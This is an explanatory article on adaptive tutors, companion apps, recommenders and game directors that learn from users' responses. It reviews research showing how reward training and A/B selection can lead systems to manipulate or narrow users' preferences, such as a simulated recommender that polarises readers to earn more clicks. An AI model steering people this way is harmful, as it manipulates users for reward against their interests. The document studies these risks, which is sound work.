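# AI game masters, tutors and companions that shape the people whose responses train them

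## Systems that adapt to people and learn from their responses

An adaptive system is software that changes what it shows a person according to how that person has behaved. A video game may send fewer enemies after a player has lost several times. A teaching program may choose the next exercise based on the last few answers, and a companion app, which offers conversation with an artificial friend or partner, may return to a worry the user mentioned last week. The organisations that make these systems often record how people respond and use those records to build the next version. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a paper on why people respond so differently to chatbots, describes chatbots that adjust to a user's ratings, the topics the user avoids and the moment the user leaves. Users also adapt to the chatbot as they learn which phrasings work and what its limits are. When the software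 then adjusts to their changed behaviour, the two adaptations reinforce each other.

### A tutor that learns from ratings

Imagine a mathematics tutor with 100 pupils. After each exercise, the pupil rates it from one to five stars. The developers use the average rating as the tutor's reward, the number they train it to raise. Easy exercises average 4.6 stars and hard ones 3.8. The first version sets equal numbers of both, so its overall average is 4.2.

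An AI tutor sets an exercise, and the pupil answers it and gives it a star rating. The exercise also changes the pupil slightly, because it provides practice, and a week of quick successes may change how much effort feels normal. The software logs the exercise, the answer and the rating. Some months later, the developers train a second version on the log, and this version sets seven easy exercises for every hard one. The average rating rises to 4.5 stars, although the exercises themselves are no better.

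So far the tutor has only catered to a taste the pupils already had. But the pupils now spend a term on easy work, and the ratings logged that term come from people the software has partly shaped. If they find hard exercises more tiresome than before, the gap in ratings between easy and hard exercises widens, and training on those ratings makes the third version even more likely to drop hard exercises altogether.

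The tutor is invented, but there is some evidence for the separate steps. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws on behavioural research to argue that people on average prefer activities that come easily to them, and that doing a thing often precedes liking it. But practice also builds skill, which makes hard things easier to like. In *Ken Utilization Layer* (2025), a university-style trial of adaptive quizzes, students with the adaptive version rated their quizzes easier and more helpful than other students rated theirs. They had chosen that version themselves, though, so the result may reflect differences between the students. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) found that people played a number-line game for longer when it was easier, but learned more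 slowly from the easiest versions. None of these studies followed a system through the full loop of shaping people and learning from their responses.

The log is also incomplete. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a paper on assistants that offer unrequested help, calls this problem selective feedback. The software records whether a pupil took a hint it offered, but when it offers none, it records nothing about whether the pupil needed one. Training on acceptance therefore favours the moments when people accept help easily, and can overlook other people who would have benefited. In the imaginary class, the data would not show that a pupil who never received a hard exercise would have enjoyed one.

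### Three timescales

Within a session, the software updates its estimate of one person and acts on it. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, does not change. Chatbots adapt this way whenever they use earlier parts of a conversation, and those with a memory feature carry the adaptation over to later days. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) distinguish both kinds of adaptation from a change in the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. A chatbot that brings up last week's quarrel has retrieved a stored note, and its parameters may not have changed.

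Retraining takes weeks or months and uses the pooled responses of many people to change the policy itself for everyone. Developers often do this through a reward model, a second model that they train to predict how people would respond to an output. They then use it to score outputs that no user has seen. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for example, describes a reward model that predicts whether users will leave a "Love" reaction.

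To decide which version to release, a company can run an A/B test, in which it assigns users at random to version A or version B, compares the two groups on some measure, and usually gives everyone the winner. According to *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025), chatbot engineers run such trials constantly and update their systems with the results. This adds an outer round of selection to the training of each version. The results of a month-long test include the effects of any change the software caused in its users during that month, even if each version was trained only on the next click. The outer round can therefore favour software that changes its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports simulations in which adding an outer round of selection was enough to bring out this kind of behaviour in programs that had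 not shown it before.

All three timescales can operate in a single product. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online science tutor that revises its estimate of a student's ability after each question and picks the next one to match. The developers also used logs from a million students to train a policy that chooses which hint or explanation to give after a wrong answer to a given question. They rewarded success on the second attempt and performance over the session, not star ratings. In a comparison across 166,000 practice sessions, students did better with the trained policy than with randomly chosen help.

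### Some machine-learning terms

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A program tries actions, receives a number after each, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states *s*, here the pupil's situation, such as skill, mood and patience;
- a set of actions *a*, such as the exercises on offer;
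- transition probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward *r*(*s*, *a*);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The goal is a policy that maximizes the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …. With γ = 0, only the rating of the present exercise matters. With γ = 0.99, a rating a hundred exercises away still has about 37% of the weight of a present one, so a policy can do better by putting the pupil into a state that yields good ratings later. *Personalized Exercise Recommendation with Semantically-Grounded Knowledge Tracing* (2025) treats the choice of exercises as this kind of problem. It uses a model of the student's knowledge to generate the transitions, and the discount factor to balance short-term and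 long-term learning gains.

A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a simpler method. The program repeatedly chooses among several options, sometimes trying a less familiar one and otherwise using the best so far. It treats each choice as having no effect on the next situation. A plain (or "multi-armed") bandit looks for the option that is best on average. A contextual bandit also uses information about the person choosing or answering, such as how able a student seems to be.

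*Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of difficulty as a contextual bandit, with one fixed estimate of proficiency for each student. The fixed estimate makes the calculation fast, but it can't represent a student whose proficiency changes. The reward, unlike the imaginary tutor's stars, is zero for a failed exercise and rises with difficulty for a solved one. A tutor with this reward would move towards the hardest work that a pupil can still manage, so the choice of reward alone can reverse the direction of the loop.

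### Adapting without learning, and learning without adapting

Plenty of systems adapt to people or learn from their responses, but not both. In many mastery-learning programs, which move a student on after enough correct work, the software estimates what each student knows and then applies rules that experts wrote. The rules may be poor, but students' responses don't change them, so they don't drift towards whatever pleases students. Schmucker and colleagues deployed bandit algorithms that learn from students' responses but don't personalise, so every student who gets a particular question wrong receives the same help.

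A system that learns from responses but doesn't adapt to individuals can still drift towards easy work for the whole class if its developers reward it for ratings. It cannot discover that one pupil is won over by praise and another by shorter exercises, or follow a person as they change. To do that, a system must both adapt to individuals and learn from what they do. Even then, the extra power may be small. Schmucker and colleagues examined whether personalised help would beat giving every student the help that worked best overall, and found that the differences between students were often too slight to yield a significant gain.

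### Game directors, tutors and companion apps

A game director is a program that changes a game's events, enemies, tasks or story during play. People also call it an AI game master, after the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game, especially when a language model narrates. *Player Modeling via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Gray, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes one example, a bandit that models the player from behaviour alone and adapts the game while it is still building that model. Tutoring systems keep a student model, a running estimate of what the learner knows. Companion apps usually combine a language model with a lasting character and stored notes about the user.

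| System | What it observes | What it can change | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game director | Wins and losses, speed, choices, quitting | Enemies, events, tasks, story | Minutes played, return visits, purchases |
| Tutor | Answers, response times, requests for hints | Next exercise, difficulty, hints, pace | Correct answers, estimated mastery, finished sessions |
| Companion app | Messages, confidences, ratings, times of return | Wording, tone, questions, which memories come up | Session length, messages sent, return visits, ratings |

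Companion apps have the widest reach in both middle columns. Li and colleagues, writing about conversational systems in general, point out that a social media feed has to infer people's interests from which visible posts they choose, whereas people tell a chatbot directly what worries them, and the chatbot can ask for more. A chatbot can also write a reply to fit the person, while a feed mostly ranks what others have written.

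In the last column, tutors come closest to measuring something the user gains. Most of the rest measure engagement, which does not by itself show benefit. The distinction is blurred even for tutors. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) describes a vocabulary tutor whose training takes into account the probability that the learner stays engaged. This made difficulty rise gradually, whereas a version trained without it introduced many new and difficult words early. The gradual rise may simply be good teaching, but it would be the start of the imaginary tutor's slide if the developers stopped checking how many words people retained. *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem* (Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2016), which let bandit algorithms pick a game's design automatically, concluded that human participation was essential to make sure the software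 optimised the right metric.

### How a score can rise

If 60 of the 100 pupils give the tutor five stars and 40 give it three, the average is 4.2. Any of four changes could raise it to 4.5 a year later, and the developers would see the same average in each case. The explanations may have become clearer, so that 30 of the dissatisfied pupils now think the improved tutor deserves four stars. Or the explanations may be the same, but those 30 pupils have come to want less from a lesson and honestly think it deserves four. If 20 of the dissatisfied pupils have left, the remaining 80 average 4.5 without anyone having changed their mind. Or 30 pupils may have noticed that giving three stars brings up a form asking what went wrong, and now give four to avoid it, although their experience hasn't changed.

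Krueger and colleagues consider a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict, either because their interests shift or because the unpredictable ones stop coming. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for this kind of change, in which a system's outputs alter its own future inputs. Dropout also affects tutoring data. Girard and colleagues warn that the later rounds of a log contain only the students who persisted, who may be more motivated or more proficient than the rest. Franklin and colleagues note that people do not always report their true preferences, and that the phrasing of a question can influence the answer.

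Random assignment does not remove the difficulty. An average score weights the success rate on each kind of request by that kind's share of all requests. A system can therefore raise its average by getting better at something or by shifting requests towards what it already does well. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with two invented chatbots that draft emails for 100 users each, where success means that the user copies the draft. Everyone starts with a routine request, and both chatbots succeed on 90% of these. But the better chatbot mostly writes excellent drafts, which encourage users to try something difficult next, while the weaker one mostly writes generic drafts. In the second round, the better chatbot receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the weaker receives 10 difficult and 80 routine. The better chatbot succeeds on 70% of difficult requests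 and the weaker on 30%, yet the better one's overall success rate in that round is lower, at 72.2% against 83.3%. Over both rounds, the weaker chatbot wins the A/B test by about 87% to 82%.

The better chatbot loses because it made its users more ambitious. The same calculation favors a chatbot that makes its users less ambitious, which Li observes it could do just by suggesting an easier follow-up task.

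It isn't necessarily wrong for software to change people, since a tutor's job is to change its pupils. But harmful changes can happen without anyone intending them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system trained on approval, clicks or watch time may learn to manipulate people even if its designers don't want it to, though it won't always act on an incentive to do so. The imaginary tutor's developers wanted happy pupils and chose a number that seemed a reasonable measure of happiness. What stops a system like theirs from raising its score by making people easier to satisfy?

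## How learning from responses can reward changing the person

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that training itself gives social media feeds a bad incentive. Reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to collect more reward, and for a feed, the relevant part of the world is the user's brain. Russell said that "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable", so that the feed can then send posts it can predict you will click on. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes the remark and turns it into something a designer can check on paper.

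They draw an arrow from each variable to whatever it affects, then look for paths from the system's decision to its reward. The system can have a "control incentive" on a variable only if one of these paths runs through it. In a feed, the choice of posts affects the user's opinions and the opinions affect clicks, so the path exists. They suggest that the feed might get more reward by making users more emotional, if emotional users are easier to predict. Breaking either arrow would remove the incentive. Nobody can stop posts from affecting opinions, but designers could reward the feed for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, so that changing those opinions would not increase the reward. The model must be free of the feed's influence, which its makers could ensure by training it on people who each saw a single post.

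A path on a diagram shows only that a system might get more reward by changing people. To find out whether it does, we need to know how much reward it gives up to change them and how much it gains afterwards.

### Scoring a person who changes

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, so it has no room for a pupil who would score the same lesson differently in June than in January. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make room by putting the person into the model. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process is a tuple ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩, in which:

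- *S* is the set of outside situations *s*;
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" θ that the person can be in, where θ covers anything that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- *A* is the set of actions *a* open to the system;
- *T*(*s*_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | *s*_t, θ_t, *a*_t) is the chance that an action leads to a given new situation and a given new cognitive state;
- *R*_θ(*s*_t, *a*_t, *s*_{t+1}) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

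An action can now change the person as well as the situation. A step also no longer has a single score, because the person would judge it differently in different cognitive states, so somebody has to decide which judgement to use.

The obvious choice of objective is the "real-time reward", which scores each step by the preferences the person holds at that step. Over a horizon of *H* steps, it is the sum of *R*_{θ_t}(*s*_t, *a*_t, *s*_{t+1}) from *t* = 0 to *t* = *H* − 1. Developers who train a recommender on clicks or a tutor on star ratings have in effect chosen this objective, perhaps without noticing, since each click or rating comes from the user as they are at that moment.

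Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can either expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out hating the idea, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure scores +100. If the system does nothing for a step, Bob goes back to normal. For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest real-time reward is to expose Bob every time, because the later rewards outweigh the initial −100.

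### A student who likes a challenge

The same thing can happen with much smaller numbers. An invented student rates hard tasks 0.6 and easy ones 0.3, and a tutor sets one kind of task in each session. After one easy session, the student's taste changes permanently, and they now rate easy tasks 0.9 and hard ones no higher than before. In the notation above, Θ has two members, "likes challenge" and "likes ease", and an easy session moves the student from the first to the second.

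A tutor that respects the student's taste sets hard tasks throughout and earns 0.6*H* over *H* sessions. A tutor that steers that taste earns 0.3 in the first session and 0.9 in each of the others, for a total of 0.3 + 0.9(*H* − 1).

| Sessions | Hard tasks throughout | Easy tasks throughout | The same easy tasks, by the student's original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
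| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 17.4 | 6.0 |

The two policies earn the same total reward over two sessions, and steering earns more over three or more. By the standards the student arrived with, steering is half as good as the other policy. Waiting to steer doesn't help the tutor, because each hard session before the switch earns 0.6 where a converted student would have given 0.9. So if steering raises the total reward at all, it raises it most when done in the first session.

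A discount factor γ gives a similar threshold. Over an endless course, hard tasks are worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and steering is worth 0.3 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ). Steering is worth more when γ is above 0.5, so a tutor trained with γ = 0.99 would steer this student at once, while one trained with γ = 0 never would.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases like this one, where the person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward per step after the change is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person. Here, "changes" means "makes the person develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing". In the example, the average is 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it, so the condition holds.

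After twenty easy sessions, the student really does prefer easy work and would rate the course 0.9 per session. A reader could fairly ask why this is a problem if the student ends up more satisfied than the hard tasks would ever have made them.

If "hard" and "easy" are swapped in the example, the same numbers describe a good teacher, who accepts one session with a grumpy student and ends up with a student who loves difficult problems. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a second example that uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is on the couch scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents this until she has started, and then she wants it. (Doing nothing scores 10 a step while Diana is tired, so two nudges total 0, against 20 for leaving her alone, and three total 100, against 30.) Many people would approve of the nudge and object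 to the conspiracy theories in Bob's case, so the mathematics must leave out whatever separates the two.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if Bob's scores are right, the case for converting him under real-time reward assumes that a person's scores can be added up over time, and that 100 points from the converted Bob are worth the same as 100 from the original. Suppose the original Bob objected so strongly to being converted that he raised his penalty in line with the time horizon, so that converting him never gave the higher total. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change, and conclude that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

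### When a learner finds the incentive

So far we have assumed the tutor has information about what an easy session does to the student. A program in training has to learn this, and many never would. Krueger and colleagues distinguish several stages between an incentive existing and a program acting on it. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to adopt the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour. In standard machine learning, for example, a program could always score better by memorising the answers to its final test, so researchers hide that incentive by keeping the test data away from it.

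A news recommender has an incentive to drive away unpredictable users, but training it only on the error of its current prediction hides that incentive. A different training method may reveal it. Even then, the program may not learn to drive those users away, because working out which articles repel which people is too hard or because other ways to improve are easier.

If a large system doesn't pursue an incentive, it is hard to tell why. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed to that learner.

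The first is a prediction problem. At each step the program predicts two random numbers, both of which average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best estimate is always (0, 0). But if the program's second prediction is above 0.5, the first number stops varying at the next step. (This follows the paper's formal definition; its introduction swaps the two numbers.) A second prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the whole variance of the first number from the next step's error. If that variance is more than 0.25, a program that gives enough weight to future error would make the worse prediction now.

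In the second test a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It can cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but costs a full point at the next. A program that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which means only the present reward counts, so the correct behaviour in this test is to defect. A program that mostly cooperates has failed, because it is giving up reward now to improve its own future circumstances. An AI tutor would be doing the same if it accepted a bad rating for one session to make the student easier to please later.

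Ordinary training passed both tests. In the first, each update moves the predictions towards ones that would have reduced the error just made, and that error doesn't include the benefit that arrives a step later.

Then they added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners train side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. After a set number of steps, the outer loop ranks them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The loss and reward stayed the same, and the discount factor was still zero. Learners in large populations now often failed, because a larger population was more likely to contain a learner that happened to invest in its future. Shorter intervals between rankings gave the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

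Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the outer loop ranks learners after their earlier actions have had time to change their surroundings, so it rewards patience, which the inner training cannot do. To check this, they used a standard reinforcement-learning method as the outer loop and had it add up reward over the whole interval. Learners cooperated in that version too, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

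Population-based training caused failures even with an interval of one step, which a longer view can't explain. The second reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be in good surroundings. Suppose one of five cooperators switches to defecting. It earns ½, the best score, and the outer loop copies it. At the next step, its earlier defection reduces its score to −½, and it drops to the bottom of the ranking. Defection therefore has trouble taking over, although it is the better move at every step.

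The correlation can do this without an outer loop. Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, failed the second test in 10 of 30 runs. Krueger and colleagues needed a special starting point to get this result, and without it the program always learned to defect. Still, it means that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

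### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a case closer to a program changing its readers, a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network chose which article to put at the top and learned to predict what users would click. Seeing a type of article at the top always raised a user's interest in that type, and the more the top article interested users, the more often they came back.

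The site can thus produce both forms of auto-induced distributional shift, since its readers' interests can change and so can the mix of readers.

Over 20 trials with matched random starting points, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Among weaker ones, population-based training was associated with slightly less change than ordinary training. It seems a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from changing its audience. The results also depended on the simulated audience turning over faster than individual tastes changed.

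Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through the copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its environment, the next learner gets the benefit and outranks it. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was groups of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

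The method did not work in the news recommender. It made no significant difference to how fast or how far readers changed under population-based training, and it slowed learning when that training was not used. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the site grow different over time, and what works on one audience may fail on another. That is discouraging for tutors and companions, whose users differ from the start and become more different.

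### Choosing between product versions

A company that picks product versions by A/B test also runs an outer loop. The versions correspond to the learners, the length of the test to the interval, and releasing the winner to everyone to copying the best learner over the worst. Krueger and colleagues don't discuss A/B tests, so the parallel is an inference from their results. It is a close parallel because users normally stay with one version for the whole test, as learners stay in one environment without context swapping.

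In other ways the pressure should be weaker. A company compares only a handful of versions, while in the simulations failure became common only with large populations. Its rounds of selection are also days or weeks apart. But designers create the versions deliberately, and a designer who notices that users like shorter exercises can propose in one afternoon a change that a random search might take thousands of attempts to find.

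The company could imitate context swapping by moving users to a different version halfway through. A version that had made its users easier to please would no longer benefit. But a version that had spent the first fortnight teaching something difficult wouldn't benefit either, because its improved students would now be using another version. Any method that stops a system from benefiting from its earlier effects on people removes the reward for good effects as well as bad ones.

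### Drift without planning

Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some kinds of influence, according to Carroll and colleagues. A system that looks two steps ahead can't discover a plan that needs ten, and it has less time to make up any reward it loses while carrying out the plans it does discover. But a system with a short horizon also fails to account for later harm. Clickbait, for example, gets a better immediate response than a decent article but leaves the user disillusioned. A system that looks one step ahead therefore always serves clickbait, while one with a longer horizon stops. This was one of the reasons YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

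Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) show in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that people's interests can also change without limit even when nobody planned it. They write μ_t(*a*) for a user's interest in item *a* at time *t*, and measure how far the user's interests as a whole have moved from where they began. The interests are "weakly degenerate" if this distance eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it later shrinks again, and "strongly degenerate" if it eventually stays above any given limit.

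The conditions for this are mild. Suppose a system keeps showing the same item indefinitely. Weak degeneracy follows if there is some level of interest above which the next showing always has a chance of raising interest further, and below which it always has a chance of lowering it. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, each change is limited in size and very high or very low interest tends, on average, to become more extreme. The result is different for people who get bored. In the simplest version, where each new level of interest is (1 + *k*) times the old one plus a constant, interest settles at a fixed level if *k* is between −2 and 0, and repetition does no lasting harm. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether exposure increases or reduces a person's interest, which is an assumption of the model.

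For their simulations, Jiang and colleagues assumed that it feeds the appetite. A simulated user saw five items at a time from a pool of 100. For a typical item that gains from exposure, a click raised the user's interest slightly and a showing without a click lowered it. Five recommenders each ran for 5,000 steps:

- one chose items at random;
- two were bandit algorithms that learned from clicks;
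- one, the "oracle", knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the current top five;
- one, the "optimal oracle", knew which items would change the user fastest and showed those.

The user's interests changed under all five systems, fastest with the optimal oracle, then the oracle, then the two bandits, and slowest with random choice. Under every system except random choice, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five.

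The plain oracle doesn't plan and has no incentive to change anyone, yet it narrowed the user's interests faster than the bandits did because it was more accurate. It found what the user liked best and showed it, which made the user like it more. A tutor with γ = 0 could do the same to a pupil who starts with a slight preference for easy tasks, strengthening that preference by continuing to assign them.

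Small random errors in the oracle's choices sped up the drift, because they sometimes led it to items whose appeal grew even faster. Larger errors slowed the drift. The best protection in these simulations was to keep exploring and adding new items. One bandit, which always tries unseen items first, stopped the drift even when the pool grew fairly slowly. The other needed a steady supply of new items, and under the two oracles the drift continued however many were added.

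The random recommender also changed its user, even though it had no goal and didn't learn. So if people's tastes narrow while they use a real product, that doesn't show that the product learned to narrow them.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) make that distinction in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They compare the policy a recommender has learned with the one the same training would have produced in an imaginary world where recommendations had no effect on what users like. If the two policies would choose differently in any situation, the recommender "exploits" user tampering. A random recommender therefore doesn't exploit user tampering, however its users change, because it would have behaved the same way in either world.

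They then used Q-learning to train a recommender of political articles, this time taking future reward into account. Five simulated users received 30 recommendations each, and every recommendation came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The users started with different chances of clicking on articles from each source. The "strong left" user, for instance, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. An article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies which found that heavy exposure to opposing views can polarise social media users.

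With both left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, apparently to identify the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. Then it returned to left-wing articles and got clicks from users who had become more partisan. Tampering appeared for every user except the centrist.

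In the second stage, each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user loses 0.3 expected clicks at first, the difference between 40% and 10%. If the user reaches the ceiling, each later left-wing article gains 0.35. With half the session left, those gains can make up for the clicks lost on a few bad recommendations. This is the same trade-off as the invented tutor's, but this recommender found it by trial and error, without being told that opinions could change.

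Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy, given enough experience. The deep versions used at industrial scale don't have this guarantee, and might settle on a harmless policy even where tampering would earn more reward. So the simulation is good evidence that tampering was the better policy in this environment, but weaker evidence that a commercial system would learn to tamper.

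They also doubt that the fix Carey and colleagues proposed is ready for use. It rewards the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions. If a user became interested in politics through friends, a system relying on a model of the user's old tastes would keep recommending little politics, which would serve the user poorly. To update the model safely, its designers would have to separate changes the system caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

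### What the simulations had built in

The obvious objection to all of these experiments is that the researchers built in the effect. Krueger and colleagues say that their news readers change "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their model of polarisation as greatly simplified, and Jiang and colleagues chose a user whose interests were bound to become extreme. If simulated users change in response to a program's choices because they were programmed to, that is no evidence about real users.

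The objection is right about the simulated users, but the experiments also varied the training method, and the effects of that were not built in. Krueger and colleagues ran the same simulated readers with and without population-based training, and the readers changed more with it. The rules for the readers did not specify which training method would exploit them. Kasirzadeh and Evans's program learned from clicks to annoy left-wing readers in the second quarter of a session, a policy the researchers had not written. These studies show that if people change in roughly this way, some ordinary training methods will produce systems that exploit it, and a developer can switch from a safe method to an unsafe one without changing the reward.

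How much that matters for a real tutor depends on quantities that a simulation can't measure. The invented student changed after one easy session, which is unrealistically fast. Suppose it takes *k* easy sessions, each rated 0.3, before easy tasks rate 0.9. Steering then earns a higher total rating than hard tasks only if the course lasts more than 2*k* sessions. For a student who needs thirty easy sessions to stop preferring hard tasks, that means a course of more than sixty sessions.

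Slow change also makes the incentive harder to find. If the ratings stay at 0.3 until the thirtieth easy session in a row, a tutor that sets easy tasks at random one time in ten will practically never reach the higher ratings. If the ratings rise a little after each easy session, each rise can reinforce the choice of easy tasks. A company with the records of a million students may not need its software to experiment, because some of those students will already have had thirty easy sessions in a row.

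## Game directors, adaptive difficulty and matchmaking

Simulated users can't show how fast real people change or how much they will put up with. Game studios have some evidence on this because they have adapted games to individual players for years, and a few have published the results. The best-known example, however, adapts to its players without learning from them.

In *Left 4 Dead* (2008), by the studio Valve, four players, the Survivors, cooperate to escape from crowds of zombies. *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, a set of slides by Booth, describes the game's director. *Counter-Strike*, an older shooting game that people played for years on comparatively few maps, inspired the design. In that game, quiet, tense spells alternate with sudden fights. Constant combat tires players and long lulls bore them, so Valve wrote the director to produce a similar rhythm.

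The director keeps a number for each Survivor, which Valve calls "emotional intensity". It goes up when zombies injure the player, in proportion to the damage, and when they incapacitate the player or push them off a ledge. It also goes up when a zombie dies nearby, and by more the closer the zombie was. It sinks back towards zero with time, but not while zombies are attacking that player. The director takes the highest of the four numbers and runs a cycle:

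- during build-up, it sends the full range of threats until the highest intensity crosses a threshold;
- it sustains this peak for another three to five seconds;
- during the fade, it holds back new threats until the intensity has dropped, so that the current fight can finish;
- during relaxation, it keeps threats to a minimum for 30 to 45 seconds, or until the team has moved far enough ahead, and then starts building up again.

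The details are random. During build-up, for instance, groups of 20 to 30 zombies rush the team at random intervals of 90 to 180 seconds, so players can't memorise the timing. Bosses appear regardless of the cycle, because leaving them out would change the pace too much.

"Emotional intensity" is a guess based on events in the game. A bored expert who takes as much damage as a terrified beginner gets the same score. Valve's designers chose the thresholds and timings, and players can't change them. Valve had a commercial goal, since Booth's slides link replayability to a growing community and continuing sales. But the director isn't designed to increase sales or playing time, so it can't learn new ways to keep people playing.

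### A manager that models the player

The Markov decision processes described earlier treat the software as the agent and the person as part of its surroundings. Thue and Bulitko, in *Procedural Game Adaptation*, a paper from 2012, swap the roles. The player is now the agent, who takes an action *a* in a state *s* and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), which could stand for fun, challenge or a sense of influence. A manager outside the game watches and changes *P*, the transition function, which fixes what each action leads to. After every action it picks

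*P*_{t+1} = the *P* in β(*s*_t, *a*_t) with the highest estimated total reward for the player,

where β(*s*, *a*) is the set of options that the designers allow at that point. The manager can't observe *R*, so it estimates it from a player model, a short list of numbers that it updates after each action.

Thue and Bulitko's example is *Annara's Tale*, a version of Little Red Riding Hood that runs on their earlier system, PaSSAGE. The player model has five numbers, one for each style of play, which could all start at 1. Attacking the wolf adds 40 to "Fighter", and talking to it adds 40 to "Storyteller". When the player later explores the forest, the manager can arrange an attack by giant spiders or a meeting with a traveller in need. It scores each action by multiplying the player's number for each style by the number the designers gave that action for the same style, then adding the results.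 Suppose the designers gave fighting the spiders 40 for Fighter and helping the traveller 40 for Storyteller. For a player who attacked the wolf, the spiders score 41 × 40 = 1,640 and the traveller scores 1 × 40 = 40, so the spiders attack.

A player who hit the wolf out of curiosity now has to fight or flee. Fighting raises the Fighter number again, and neither option lets the player show a liking for conversation. An early guess about a player's taste limits the later evidence about it, even in a system that isn't designed to change that taste.

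*Left 4 Dead* fits the same framework. Its manager chooses between a transition function that adds enemies and one that doesn't, as if adding them earned +1 when the intensity was low and −1 when it was high. In both games, the designers wrote the rule that turns behaviour into estimates. The software learns about each player during play, but the rule doesn't change between players. Thue and Bulitko report that PaSSAGE improved players' enjoyment in earlier tests, but *Adventures of AI Directors Early in the Development of Nightingale*, by Yu, Guzdial and colleagues, describes its effectiveness for players in general as inconclusive.

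### Steering towards the author's story

A drama manager is a program that guides a player through an interactive story. Thue and Bulitko trace one line of this work to a 1997 dissertation by Weyhrauch, in which the reward encodes the designer's idea of a good experience. The manager receives this reward, and the player is part of its environment. Roberts, Isbell and colleagues continued this line in 2006 with a type of decision process that targets a particular distribution of stories. An author might want a betrayal to come late in most playthroughs and early in a few, and the manager would choose events to approach that mix. Managers of this kind trigger the next event directly, while others give instructions to characters in the story, who work out how to carry them out.

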